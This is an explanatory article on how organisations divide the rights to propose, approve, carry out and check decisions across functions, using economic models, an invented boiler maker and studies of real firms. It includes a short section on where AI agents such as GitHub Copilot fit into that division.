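# Centralised and distributed decision rights across an organisation's functions, and where AI agents fit

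## What is a decision right, and how can it be divided?

A decision right is the recognised power to decide on an action and have it carried out. A shop assistant who may take back a faulty kettle without calling the manager holds one, and so does a board of directors that may sell a subsidiary. Organisations divide these rights unevenly, and the division tends to depend on the kind of work. People who answer customers' calls, for example, can often settle more on their own than people who pay invoices. Economists, accountants and safety engineers have written about how to divide decision rights, nearly always with human employees in mind. Companies now let AI systems take some of the same actions, such as changing software, and have to decide what those systems may do without approval.

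*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992), an economics paper, defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". The decision has to take effect, so an employee who promises a refund that the payment system then rejects never held the right to give it. "Right" here means that someone has the power, whether or not they ought to have it. An employee's rights are also more limited than an owner's. Jensen and Meckling's machine operator, for example, may run and maintain the machine but may not sell it and keep the money. In a company, every decision right starts, in principle, with the board and the chief executive's office, which assign rights to everyone else.

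A function is a part of an organisation defined by its kind of work, such as finance or customer service. Discretion is the range of choices that a person, team or AI agent may make without asking. Someone can have a right but hardly any discretion, such as a clerk who has the right to make a payment but must pay the exact sum on the date set in the contract.

### Four decisions at an invented boiler maker

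Take an invented firm that makes gas boilers for homes in the European Union. The boilers connect to the internet, and households control their heating from an app. Its staff face these four decisions, among many others:

- **Refunding a customer.** A repair engineer missed an appointment and the customer wants €90 back.
- **Paying a supplier.** An invoice for €18,000 has arrived for a batch of pumps.
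- **Changing the app.** The product team wants to redesign the screen on which households set their heating schedule.
- **Changing the overheating cut-off.** The cut-off is the device that shuts the burner down when the water gets too hot. A safety engineer wants to alter the temperature at which it trips.

The app and the cut-off both affect when the burner runs, but the European Union's regulation on gas appliances (2016) forbids any design in which a controlling device overrules a safety device. No command from the app may therefore keep the burner on once the cut-off has tripped. The regulation also limits what the firm can decide by itself. If a manufacturer modifies an approved boiler in a way that may affect its compliance with the safety requirements, it needs additional approval from a "notified body", an outside organisation that examines the design.

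### The four steps of a decision

It is natural to ask who makes each of these decisions, and the question usually has more than one answer. Jensen had shown why in earlier work with the economist Eugene Fama. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, break a decision into four steps:

1. **Initiation**: coming up with a proposal.
2. **Ratification**: choosing which proposals go ahead.
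3. **Implementation**: carrying out the ones that do.
4. **Monitoring**: measuring how well the people involved performed, and rewarding them accordingly.

A decision can be divided into four steps, which are proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation) and checking it afterwards (monitoring). Fama and Jensen observe that the same people usually initiate and implement decisions, and they call these two steps decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control.

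At the invented boiler maker, a service representative takes the first three steps of the refund in a few minutes. The representative hears the complaint and thinks of giving €90 back (initiation), decides to do it (ratification) and sends the money from the same screen (implementation). A quality team at head office does the monitoring by checking a sample of refunds each month.

The supplier's €18,000 payment involves more people. A purchasing clerk matches the invoice to the order and delivery note, and proposes payment. The finance manager approves it. A payments clerk, who can neither create an invoice nor approve one, releases the money. At the end of the month, an accountant compares the bank statement with the firm's records. Accountants call this segregation of duties.

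With the other two decisions added, the invented firm's rights look like this:

| Decision | Initiate | Ratify | Implement | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | Service representative | The same representative | The same representative | Quality team at head office |
| Pay a supplier | Purchasing clerk | Finance manager | Payments clerk | Accountant |
| Change the app | Product team | A second developer in the team | Product team | Product team, using fault reports |
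| Change the cut-off | Safety engineer | An office outside the project, then the notified body | Factory | The office outside the project, using reports from homes |

Under Fama and Jensen's test, an organisation has separated management from control if no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. The same person can still manage some decisions and control others, as the finance manager does when proposing a new accounting system for the board to approve. The supplier payment passes the test easily. The refund passes only because of the quality team's monthly sample, without which one person would hold the rights to all four steps.

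### Why "centralised" needs four answers

A decision right is centralised when someone near the top, or one specialist office, holds it, and distributed when the many people or teams doing the work hold it. Jensen and Meckling draw this as a line, with the chief executive's office at one end and distance measured in levels of hierarchy. They use the line to discuss a trade-off between local knowledge and control, but it can also show how centralised a right is, if each right is measured separately. They note that the analysis applies to both management rights and control rights, and the two can sit at different distances from the top.

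So we need to ask whether customer service is centralised separately for each of the four steps. At the boiler maker, dozens of representatives propose, approve and pay refunds, and one team at head office checks them. Any department that orders something can propose a supplier payment, but the finance office approves, pays and checks it. Proposing is distributed in both functions and checking is centralised in both, so looking at either step alone would miss that they differ in who approves and who pays.

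Measuring centralisation by level in the hierarchy also leaves out who gets a right within a given level, a choice Jensen and Meckling set aside for simplicity. The office that approves changes to the cut-off may rank no higher than the project whose design it approves. Its approval right is still centralised, because that one office holds it for every boiler the firm makes.

### Approving, checking and stopping

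Ratification and monitoring are both forms of control, but only ratification can stop a decision before it is carried out. If the finance manager refuses to approve the €18,000, the money is not spent. If the quality team finds a foolish refund three weeks later, it can retrain the representative or tighten the rules, but the customer already has the €90. Auditors call measures that act beforehand preventive controls and measures that find errors afterwards detective controls. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), written for federal managers, emphasises preventive controls. A preventive control does not need an approver. For example, the boiler maker's payment system could reject every refund above €150 without anyone reviewing the case.

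A person can also hold the right to stop work without the right to approve it. US rules for offshore oil and gas operations, published in the eCFR (the online edition of the country's federal regulations), require operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work or decline a task when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work may resume only when the one person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger is absent or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing.

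At the invented boiler maker, a technician who smells gas during a test of the new cut-off can shut the test down, but that right gives the technician no say in whether the design goes into production. The right to stop therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the four steps. It interrupts implementation, and the decision then returns to whoever holds the right to approve.

### Formal and real authority

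The table of the boiler maker's rights shows who officially decides, but it may be a poor guide to whose view prevails. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the official right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Their standard case is an overloaded boss who can overrule a subordinate at any time but knows much less about the matter. As long as the two want roughly similar things, the boss does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to pick an alternative without that knowledge. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss keeps formal authority.

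In their model, the boss learns how good the options are with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks their own preferred option. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate's proposal goes through. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose the boiler maker's finance manager signs every payment that goes out but properly looks into only one proposed payment in ten, while the purchasing clerk understands nine in ten. Then the clerk's judgement settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the cases, the manager's settles 10%, and the remaining 9% wait.

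Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) take this scepticism about official rights further in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. They argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate, so formal authority exists only at the top and everything below it is informal delegation. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, allow that a contract can give an employee an irrevocable right to a particular decision. Baker and colleagues seem to describe most of the boiler maker's decisions better, since the chief executive could take away the representatives' refund rights at any time. The cut-off is an exception, because the notified body's power to approve it comes from the law and no one inside the firm can overturn a refusal.

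### The instruments that assign rights

Job descriptions are often the best written source on who may decide what, according to Jensen and Meckling, though an organisation also builds up an unwritten "common law" of habits and precedents. Some firms draw up a RACI chart, which marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each decision. *Getting decision rights right*, by the Deloitte consultants McDowell and Mallon, describes a version in which the accountable person makes the decision and the responsible person carries it out. These two roles cover ratifying and implementing, but the chart has no letter for the person who checks afterwards.

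Budgets also assign rights, and the form of a budget determines how much discretion a manager has. Jensen and Meckling compare several forms. A physical budget lets a manager use particular things, such as a van or a floor of offices, but normally not swap them for something else. A money budget lets the manager choose what to buy. A line budget is a money budget that fixes the sum for each category and forbids moving funds between them, which removes most of that choice. Budgets can also grow with activity, for example as a share of revenue, or come with a separate cap on the number of staff. An outright rule, such as "no boiler leaves the factory with its cut-off disconnected", is blunter still because it removes an option from everyone.

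An approval limit is the largest amount a person may approve, or the kinds of action they may take, before someone else must approve. A delegation-of-authority schedule lists these limits by post. The University of Otago's *Schedule of Financial Delegations*, which the New Zealand university's council approved in December 2025, runs from the Vice-Chancellor, who may agree contracts of up to $7.5 million, through heads of academic cost centres, who have a limit of $75,000, to administrative staff, who may approve single operating purchases under $5,000. Most of the spending entries also carry the words "within approved budget", so a purchase must fit both the post's limit and what is left of the year's budget. The schedule also separates paying from agreeing to spend. The chief financial officer may settle liabilities in single transactions of up to just under $10 million, which is a right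 to pay what the university already owes.

Such schedules need rules about routing and evasion. At California State University, Stanislaus, which has five levels of approver, a request goes straight to the level that can approve it, so a $50,000 purchase reaches a vice president without going through a dean. The Banff Centre, a Canadian arts institution, forbids staff to split a purchase to get under a limit. A limit on the amount does not by itself stop people from approving their own requests. Sacramento State's *Level 5 DOA & P2P Requisition Approvals* (2026) announced that the purchasing system could no longer automatically approve requests from people who had authority to approve purchases of up to $5,000. Another approver must now approve these requests.

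Some limits apply whatever the amount. In the UK, HM Treasury sends government departments letters that set the sums they may spend without asking. But it cannot delegate approval of spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive" (repercussive spending could have costly effects elsewhere in government), so even a small payment of that kind needs the Treasury's consent.

### AI agents and the four steps

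An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing code. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent more fully as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapts as inputs and circumstances change. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems, generally several coordinated agents that divide a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

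An organisation can give an agent one or more of the four steps. For example, on GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, an AI agent called Copilot can initiate a change by writing it and opening a "pull request", a proposal to add it to the main code. If the project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so someone else has to ratify it.

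Copilot can also review other people's proposals. By default, according to GitHub, it leaves comments that don't count towards the required approvals, so it acts as an adviser to whoever ratifies. Since September 2026, projects have been able to turn on a setting that gives Copilot a share in ratification. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, with this setting, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number and, like a person's, lapses if someone changes the code afterwards.

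The invented boiler maker could divide its refund decisions in the same way. An agent might suggest an amount and leave the rest to the representative, or approve the refund, or send the money through the payment system. Another agent might review every refund overnight, replacing the monthly sample. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an agent that only suggests amounts has no formal authority over refunds, but it has most of the real authority if the representatives accept its figure nearly every time.

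## Why would one organisation give its functions different amounts of discretion?

The boiler maker lets a service representative approve a refund alone but reserves approval of a supplier's invoice for the finance manager. Several economic models could explain this difference. Each focuses on one or two things that can go wrong. The person deciding may know too little, want something else, make no effort to find out, clash with another team, or make a mistake. All the boiler maker's figures below are invented.

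### Poor information against agency cost

Jensen and Meckling start from local knowledge, which they call specific knowledge and define as knowledge that is costly to pass on to someone else. They count it as passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act, so the cost includes the recipient's time and any opportunity lost while they learn.

It is often hard to give head office the facts it needs because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. A representative may hear that the customer took a day's unpaid leave, that an engineer also failed to come last month, and that there is a new baby in the house. Each fact would fit in one line of an email, but a manager at head office would need all such details from every call to decide refunds as well as the representative does, and would use few of them.

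Prices and quantities are easy to pass on, and a supplier's invoice contains little else. The finance office can compare the numbers of pumps ordered, delivered and billed without visiting the warehouse.

If knowledge were the only consideration, an organisation would leave most decisions to the people doing the work. Agency cost is a reason to keep decisions higher up. It arises because a delegate's goals differ from the organisation's, and Jensen and Meckling include in it both the cost of running controls and the losses that occur despite them. An owner who makes a bad decision about an asset bears the fall in its value, while a representative who refunds too easily gets a pleasant end to the call and loses nothing. Franchising narrows this gap by selling a manager the right to run a unit and, with some restrictions, to resell it, so the manager gains or loses with the unit's value. A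 firm can't do that for every decision without turning its employees into separate firms.

Jensen and Meckling then move a single decision right down the hierarchy, away from the chief executive. The cost of poor information falls until the right reaches the person with the relevant knowledge. Agency cost is zero in the chief executive's office and rises by more with each level. The best place for the right is where the two costs add up to the least. For the right to approve, the boiler maker's average costs per case in euros might look like this, with the finance manager's office counted as headquarters:

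| | Headquarters | Department | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund: poor information | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Refund: agency cost | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Refund: total** | **12** | **7** | **4** |
| Supplier payment: poor information | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Supplier payment: agency cost | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| **Supplier payment: total** | **3** | **6** | **16** |

The refund right belongs at the desk, where the total cost is 4. Moving it from headquarters to the department cuts information cost by 6 and adds 1 in agency cost, and moving it on to the desk cuts information cost by another 5 and adds 2 in agency cost. The payment right belongs at headquarters, where the total cost is 3, because moving it even to the department cuts information cost by only 1 and adds 4 in agency cost. Neither result is close, and the representatives' agency cost would have to more than double, from 3 to above 6, before the department became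 the better place to decide refunds.

Some cost remains even when the decision is made in the best place. The €4 per refund includes the cost of the monthly sample and of some refunds that the firm should not have given, so finding one such refund doesn't by itself show that representatives have too much discretion.

Local knowledge can also be near the top of the hierarchy. Jensen and Meckling's example is the chief financial officer, who probably knows most about how the company should raise money. They also count scientific knowledge as specific, because it is hard to teach even though it applies everywhere. At the boiler maker, few people understand how a burner overheats. Some of them must have the right to approve a new cut-off, but they can work in a central office.

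Better information technology can centralise or decentralise decisions, depending on whether it carries knowledge up to headquarters or down to local managers. Jensen and Meckling describe how Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed, timely data from its shops to direct them from headquarters, sometimes hour by hour. The department store chain J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who could then choose stock to suit local tastes. Technology that makes delegates' performance easier to measure also favours delegation, because it lowers agency cost.

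This trade-off is the most useful starting point for comparing functions, but the two costs don't appear in a set of accounts, so a manager could justify almost any arrangement by choosing convenient numbers. The diagram also treats each right separately and assumes that people have the knowledge that goes with their position, when their effort to acquire it may depend on whether they get to decide.

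### Effort and loss of control

Aghion and Tirole model that dependence. The boss's chance of learning how good the options are, *E*, and the subordinate's, *e*, each depend on effort. When the boss has formal authority, the subordinate's findings count only if the boss has failed to learn this, so learning is worth (1 − *E*) × *b* to the subordinate, where *b* is the benefit of getting their preferred option. When the subordinate has formal authority, their findings always count, and learning is worth (1 − *βE*) × *b*, where *β* is the share of *b* that the subordinate gets on average from the boss's preferred option. Since *β* is at most 1, formal authority gives the subordinate more reason to learn. The boss then has less reason to, so *E* falls.

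Suppose the product director's preferred redesign of the heating app's schedule screen would be worth 100 to the boiler maker, and the designer's would be worth 80 on average. If the director decides, the director has a 30% chance of learning how the possible redesigns compare, and the designer has a 50% chance. The firm can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 80 = 58. If the designer decides, the designer's chance rises to 80% and the director's falls to 10%, so the firm can expect 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 66. Neither figure counts anyone's time. The firm can expect more from delegating, even though it now gets the designer's favourite when the director knows of something better.

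That loss of control grows as their goals diverge. If the designer's favourite were worth only 30 to the firm, and both made the same effort as before, the director's decision would be worth about 40 and the designer's 26.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors should delegate decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the subordinate, that they can trust the subordinate with, or that are too new for them to have much experience of. Superiors should keep the decisions they already know well. Aghion and Tirole think this fits how companies divide decisions between the centre and their divisions. The centre has traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, while divisions often decide on manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment.

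The argument applies to decisions where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Aghion and Tirole contrast these with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking improves behaviour, and there is no initiative to stifle. Supplier payments seem to fall mostly into this second group. The boiler maker wants its designers to search for ideas nobody asked for, but it doesn't want a payments clerk to be inventive about whom to pay. The model therefore gives a reason for discretion in product development that hardly applies to finance.

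Delegation also has to be believable. If Baker and colleagues are right that a boss can always overturn a subordinate, the designer may make less effort, expecting the director to interfere. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can make delegation believable by earning a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, or by having too many subordinates to interfere with them all. In their model it is always best to overload the boss, meaning to assign so many subordinates that one more would lower profit if the subordinates' efforts stayed the same. This does not necessarily justify overload in general, since real managers are often overloaded for worse reasons.

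The basic model assumes that the subordinate's preferred option doesn't harm the boss on average, so it leaves out the worst cases, such as fraudulent invoices and dangerous cut-offs. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that full delegation may be a mistake where a subordinate could impose very bad decisions. The basic model also assumes that the subordinate doesn't respond to money. When they relax this assumption, paying for results increases the subordinate's real authority, because the subordinate tries harder and the boss checks less.

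### Why not just ask for advice?

A superior who lacks local knowledge could also ask the people who have it and then make the decision. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) shows that the superior does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate, as long as the conflict between their goals is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Asking for advice loses some of the knowledge, because people slant their advice towards what they want and a superior who expects this discounts it.

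Refunds can show how much discretion to give a function. Suppose the right refund is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100, and only the representative knows which. Representatives are soft-hearted and always want to give €10 more than is right. If they decide the amount, every refund is €10 too high.

Now suppose a manager at head office decides after asking the representatives. The manager can't trust exact figures, because the representatives would inflate them. At most, the manager can rely on a rough answer about whether the case is small (below €30) or large. The manager then pays the midpoint of the range, which is €15 for a small case and €65 for a large one. A representative with a €30 case would like to pay €40, which is halfway between the two payments, and so has nothing to gain by lying. Representatives with smaller cases prefer €15 and those with larger cases prefer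 €65, so they tell the truth as well. But the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is now about €18, compared with €10 under delegation.

In this example, delegation works better until the representatives want to overpay by about €29. Beyond that, the manager does better to pay everyone €50 without consulting anyone. The manager's uncertainty matters as much as the representatives' generosity. If the right refund never exceeded €20, a flat €10 for everyone would typically be wrong by only about €6, so the firm should not delegate to people who overpay by €10.

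A finance manager usually has little uncertainty about an invoice, since it either matches the order or doesn't, and a dishonest clerk's goals could be very different from the firm's. Both conditions in Dessein's result therefore count against delegating payments.

The result also depends on the decision being a matter of degree, such as how much to refund. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on decisions to approve or refuse a project, finds that an uninformed superior gets the same outcome from asking for a recommendation as from delegating. If that carries over to invoices, the finance manager loses nothing by asking the purchasing clerk for a recommendation and keeping the final decision. In another exception, described in *Informational control and organizational design*, communication can beat delegation even when the superior's and expert's goals are close, if the superior can limit how precise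 the expert's information is.

There is less agreement about vetoes. Dessein finds that a superior who delegates but keeps a veto is typically worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of goals is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this with a model in which full delegation has no such advantage. So the theory gives no general answer on whether an approval step helps when people's goals differ moderately.

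These comparisons take the subordinate's knowledge as given, so they omit the effort of acquiring it, which is central to Aghion and Tirole's model. They also deal with one decision at a time.

### Coordination between teams

Many decisions have to fit with someone else's. Centralising them lets one person make both decisions and ensure that they match. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that centralising can still be the wrong choice, even when coordination is very important.

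Their model has two divisions, each with a manager who alone knows the local conditions. At the boiler maker these could be the Italian and Dutch product teams, each choosing the app's default heating schedule. A schedule should suit the country's winters, but the firm saves on programming and support if the two schedules are alike. The Italian team's loss is

(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the schedules that the firm adopts in Italy and the Netherlands, *θ*₁ is the schedule that would suit Italy best, and *δ* is the importance of coordination. The Dutch team's loss has the same form. Each manager puts a weight *λ* on their own division's profit and 1 − *λ* on the other's, with *λ* between ½ (even-handed) and 1 (caring only about their own). Headquarters cares equally about both but knows neither country's conditions.

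Under centralisation, both managers report to headquarters, which chooses both schedules. Under decentralisation, the managers talk to each other and then each chooses their own schedule. Nobody can verify what the managers say or commit in advance to a response.

As coordination becomes more important, headquarters moves both schedules closer to a compromise. Each manager then exaggerates more to pull the compromise their way, and headquarters learns less. When the managers decide for themselves, they exaggerate less and learn more from each other as coordination becomes more important. Each needs to know what the other will do and responds more to what the other says, so there is less to gain from exaggerating. The managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important and eventually disappears.

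Alonso and colleagues prove that local control performs better than control by headquarters if *λ* is above ½ and at most 17/28 (about 0.61), however important coordination is. Local control also performs better for any *λ* above ½ if coordination matters little enough. Headquarters control performs better only when coordination is important and the managers strongly favour their own divisions.

These advantages can be small. Suppose *δ* = 2, so that each division loses twice as much from a mismatch between the schedules as from an equally large misfit with its own country. On a scale where ignoring local conditions completely would give a loss of 100, the formulas of Alonso and colleagues give a loss of 46.7 under local control and 46.8 under headquarters when *λ* is 0.6. When *λ* is 0.9, the losses are 52.7 and 50.3. The choice therefore hardly matters at 0.6, and the theorem is better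 read as a reason not to centralise automatically than as a strong case for local control.

Much of the result depends on the divisions being symmetric, meaning that they are the same size, need coordination equally and decide at the same time. If one manager decides first, they can suit local conditions and leave the other to adjust. For any bias above ½, control by headquarters then works better once coordination is important enough, though local control still works better if the bias is small enough for the given need to coordinate. Much the same holds when one division needs coordination more than the other. At the boiler maker, two country teams fit the model fairly well. The app and the cut-off don't, because the app has to respect the cut-off but the cut-off doesn't depend on the app.

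A firm can also change how much its managers favour their own divisions. Before 1918, General Motors paid division managers a share of their own division's profit whatever the corporation earned, which encouraged some to act against the corporation's interests. It later set up committees in which managers from different divisions exchanged information, and tied bonuses to both divisional and company profit. In the 1990s, BP's oil exploration division similarly set up groups in which unit heads shared ideas, and used promotions to reward helping other units. Alonso and colleagues offer these cases as informal evidence that decentralisation works better with balanced incentives. The cases are apparent successes chosen after the fact, so they illustrate the model more than they test it.

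Jensen and Meckling argue for delegation because knowledge is hard to pass on. Alonso and colleagues argue that organisations may still need to delegate when communication is easy. In their model, managers can send messages without effort or expense, but headquarters still ends up poorly informed because the managers have reasons to distort what they know.

Their model leaves out lazy managers, honest mistakes and long chains of delegation. It also assumes that losses grow smoothly, so one mismatch can't cause a disaster. Dessein and Holden (2021) model a hierarchy in which managers ignore how their decisions affect activities outside their own remit. Each level down has a smaller remit, so a team may harm others without noticing, even if its members are entirely loyal to the firm.

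### Honest mistakes

People with good information and good intentions still misjudge things. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) ask how an organisation's structure turns individual errors into collective ones. In their model, proposals are either good or bad, and each person who screens them sometimes misjudges which they are.

Suppose each of two screeners accepts 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and that they err independently. The organisation could require both to accept a proposal, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, or let either accept it, which they call a polyarchy. The hierarchy accepts 64% of good proposals (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). The polyarchy rejects a proposal only when both screeners reject it, so it accepts 96% of good proposals (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). A larger organisation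 can combine the two, for example by having two pairs of screeners and accepting a proposal if both members of either pair agree.

| Who must accept | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two people | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two people | 96% | 51% |
| Both members of either of two pairs | 87% | 17% |

Two pairs make fewer errors of both kinds than one person. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation with enough such layers could screen proposals perfectly, and that only the cost of the screeners prevents it.

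Requiring both people's approval gives a different result from requiring either's only when the two disagree. Out of 100 good and 100 bad proposals, they will disagree on about 32 good and 42 bad ones. If either person's approval is enough, all of these are accepted, bringing the gains from 32 good proposals and the losses from 42 bad ones. Requiring both is therefore better when the loss from a bad proposal is more than 32/42, or about 0.76, of the gain from a good one. The same threshold determines whether adding a second compulsory approver is better than letting one person decide alone, before counting the approver's time.

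The threshold changes a lot when good and bad proposals are not equally common. Suppose 99 of every 100 invoices at the boiler maker are genuine and its two clerks make errors at the same rates as before. A second approval is then worthwhile only if paying a false invoice loses the firm at least about 75 times what paying a genuine one gains. If paying a genuine invoice promptly is worth €50 to the firm, and paying a false one loses the whole amount, the second approval is worthwhile for invoices above about €3,800. The firm could set an approval limit this way, and the €18,000 for pumps would be well above it.

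A firm may let either of two people approve a refund without planning to, because a customer who is refused can ring again and try another representative. With half of all claims unjustified, allowing the second attempt would still be worthwhile if a justified refund gained the firm €200 in goodwill and an unjustified one cost it €90, a loss-to-gain ratio of 0.45.

The calculation does not include the time that review takes. If both people must approve, the second checks every invoice that the first has passed, which is about 80 of every 100 in the example. If either approval is enough, the second checks only the 20 or so that the first has rejected. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) mentions the hours and delays that joint decisions involve, and Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, stresses that the timing of a decision matters as well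 as its accuracy.

Sah and Stiglitz's basic model also leaves out incentives, though a second approver may do more good by discouraging false invoices than by catching them. But a second approval is worth much less when the two approvers share information or rarely disagree. For example, a finance manager who relies on the clerk's own spreadsheet will repeat the clerk's mistakes, and the firm will pay more than 9% of the false invoices.

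### What separates the functions

None of these models contains all the costs, and they can disagree about the same decision. Together they suggest six things to ask about it. For the boiler maker's four decisions, the answers might be:

| | Refund | Supplier payment | App change | Cut-off change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Much, with the representative | Little | Much, in the product team | Much, among a few specialists |
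| Agency cost of delegating | Low | High | Low | Moderate, as projects have deadlines |
| Need for coordination | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Size of a bad loss | Small | Large | Usually small | Injury or death |
| Can the firm undo it? | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually, within hours | Not once someone is hurt |
| Outside legal duties | Some | Some | Some | Outside approval |

A firm needs to consider the size of a loss together with whether it can undo it. A mistaken €90 refund is hard to take back, but the loss is tolerable. A large loss may also be tolerable if someone can stop it early. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, a subordinate acts without approval and the superior can step in afterwards at some cost. The superior steps in only when stopping the mistake costs less than letting it continue, so the subordinate keeps more initiative than under prior approval.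 The superior still has more control than under full delegation.

Suppose it costs the boiler maker €500 to restore the old version of a screen in the app. The product director will undo a change that is losing €5,000 but leave one that is losing €200, so the team can release most changes without asking. Now suppose the firm has fitted a faulty cut-off in 20,000 homes and each repair visit costs €100. Reversing that decision would cost €2 million, and someone might be hurt before the repair. In that case, being able to reverse a decision later is a poor substitute for approving it beforehand, even if the engineers are knowledgeable and have worked hard.

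Legal duties affect discretion in two ways. Jensen and Meckling argue that regulation tends to centralise decisions because the office that deals with the regulator builds up knowledge that others in the firm lack. The law can also take a choice away from the firm, as when the boiler maker needs a notified body's approval for a new cut-off. The firm can't skip that step, even if doing so would reduce information costs. But the duty covers only approval, so the firm can still let any engineer, or a repair worker who keeps seeing the same fault, propose a different trip temperature.

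## Do firms really vary discretion by function, and does it help?

Economic theory gives a firm reasons to let its service desk decide more than its payments office. Good evidence shows that firms give their parts different amounts of discretion, but the evidence that they gain from it is weaker. None of the main studies compares customer service, finance, product development and safety engineering inside one firm, so part of the comparison rests on studies of other departments, or of one kind of decision in many firms.

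### Sales, production and research in six firms

The classic comparison of departments is *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967), by the management scholars Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch. They compared sales, production and research in six chemical processing companies. They used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, according to the management podcast Talking About Organizations in its episode on the article. Each department deals with a different part of the outside world: sales with the market, production with the technical and economic problems of running a plant, and research with science.

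The departments differed in formality, time horizon and goals. Production had the most formal structure, with tighter rules and closer review of performance, and research had the least formal. Researchers worked on problems that might take years to produce results, while sales and production staff dealt with matters that were settled much sooner. Sales staff cared most about customers, production staff about cost and efficiency, and researchers about scientific knowledge. The differences in formality make sense if formality depends on how predictable the work is. A plant manager soon finds out that a batch has failed and can write a rule to prevent it happening again, but nobody can write such a rule for an untried experiment.

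Lawrence and Lorsch called these differences "differentiation", and the quality of cooperation between departments "integration". Differentiation makes integration harder, because people with different deadlines and goals agree less easily. In the most successful companies, departments differed as much as their surroundings required and still worked together well.

Six firms are weak evidence for that claim about performance. If you picked two of the six at random, they would be the two best performers one time in fifteen, so even a perfect match between good organisation and good results could easily be luck. Success might also cause good cooperation, since departments have less to fight about when money is plentiful, and executives at a thriving company may describe its internal relations more kindly. The differences between departments are more believable, because they appeared within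 companies and fit the work each department did. But formality is only a rough guide to decision rights, since a factory can have a thick rulebook and still let a shift supervisor decide when to stop a machine.

### Departments and tasks in one retailer

*Coordination and Organization Design* (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2021) measures authority directly, through a survey of all 189 department managers at 12 large general stores in the Tokyo area, of whom 168 gave usable answers. The stores belong to one retailer and have up to 23 departments, such as fish, cosmetics and IT. The managers all hold the same rank and work under the same pay scheme, so neither can explain differences in their authority.

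The company listed 15 tasks, including pricing, ordering and training, and each manager marked the ones that were part of their job. Dessein and colleagues measured each manager's authority by the number of tasks marked. This measure is rough because a manager whose job includes pricing may still have to agree prices with a superior, although one whose job excludes it clearly has no authority over prices.

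Authority varied much more between departments than between stores. The average number of tasks ranged from 5 in one department to just over 14 in another. The standard deviation of these averages was 2.8 tasks across departments, against 0.9 across stores. Deli managers had more tasks than most, and IT and cashier managers had fewer. Some of this variation reflects specialisation, since tasks such as pricing food don't arise in IT. Still, the pattern is direct evidence that one firm can give its departments very different jobs, fairly consistently across sites.

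Dessein and colleagues mainly wanted to know who should make decisions when local demand is unpredictable. They argue that it depends on whether departments have to adjust together. The fish department is among those that need the least coordination, so its manager can respond to a slow afternoon without involving anyone else. But headquarters sometimes asks a store to put on a "World's Fair" promotion at short notice because a foreign ambassador is coming. Many departments then have to change their stock, signs, prices and staffing at once, and the store manager is better placed to organise that.

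The survey fits this argument. When uncertainty about demand was high rather than low, managers who reported a low need for coordination had authority over about 28% more tasks, while those who reported a high need had authority over about 10% fewer. On average, uncertainty had no significant relationship with authority, so a study that left out coordination would have missed both patterns. Dessein and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 130 sales departments when they measured uncertainty by the gap between planned and actual monthly sales instead of the managers' own ratings. The two measures are almost uncorrelated (0.01), however, so they seem to capture different kinds of uncertainty.

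How well the superior understands the department also seems to matter, regardless of the need for coordination. Managers had more tasks when they had more experience relative to the senior manager above them, as we would expect from Jensen and Meckling's account of local knowledge.

The study also compares types of task, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the way the tasks were grouped produces part of the result. Dessein and colleagues classed marketing, customer service, property, IT and e-commerce as coordination-intensive, and found that department managers were less likely to be responsible for them. They based this grouping on managers' ratings of their discretion when coordinating with peers, and scored a task as zero if it was outside the manager's job. Tasks that few managers were responsible for therefore tended to end up in the coordination-intensive group.

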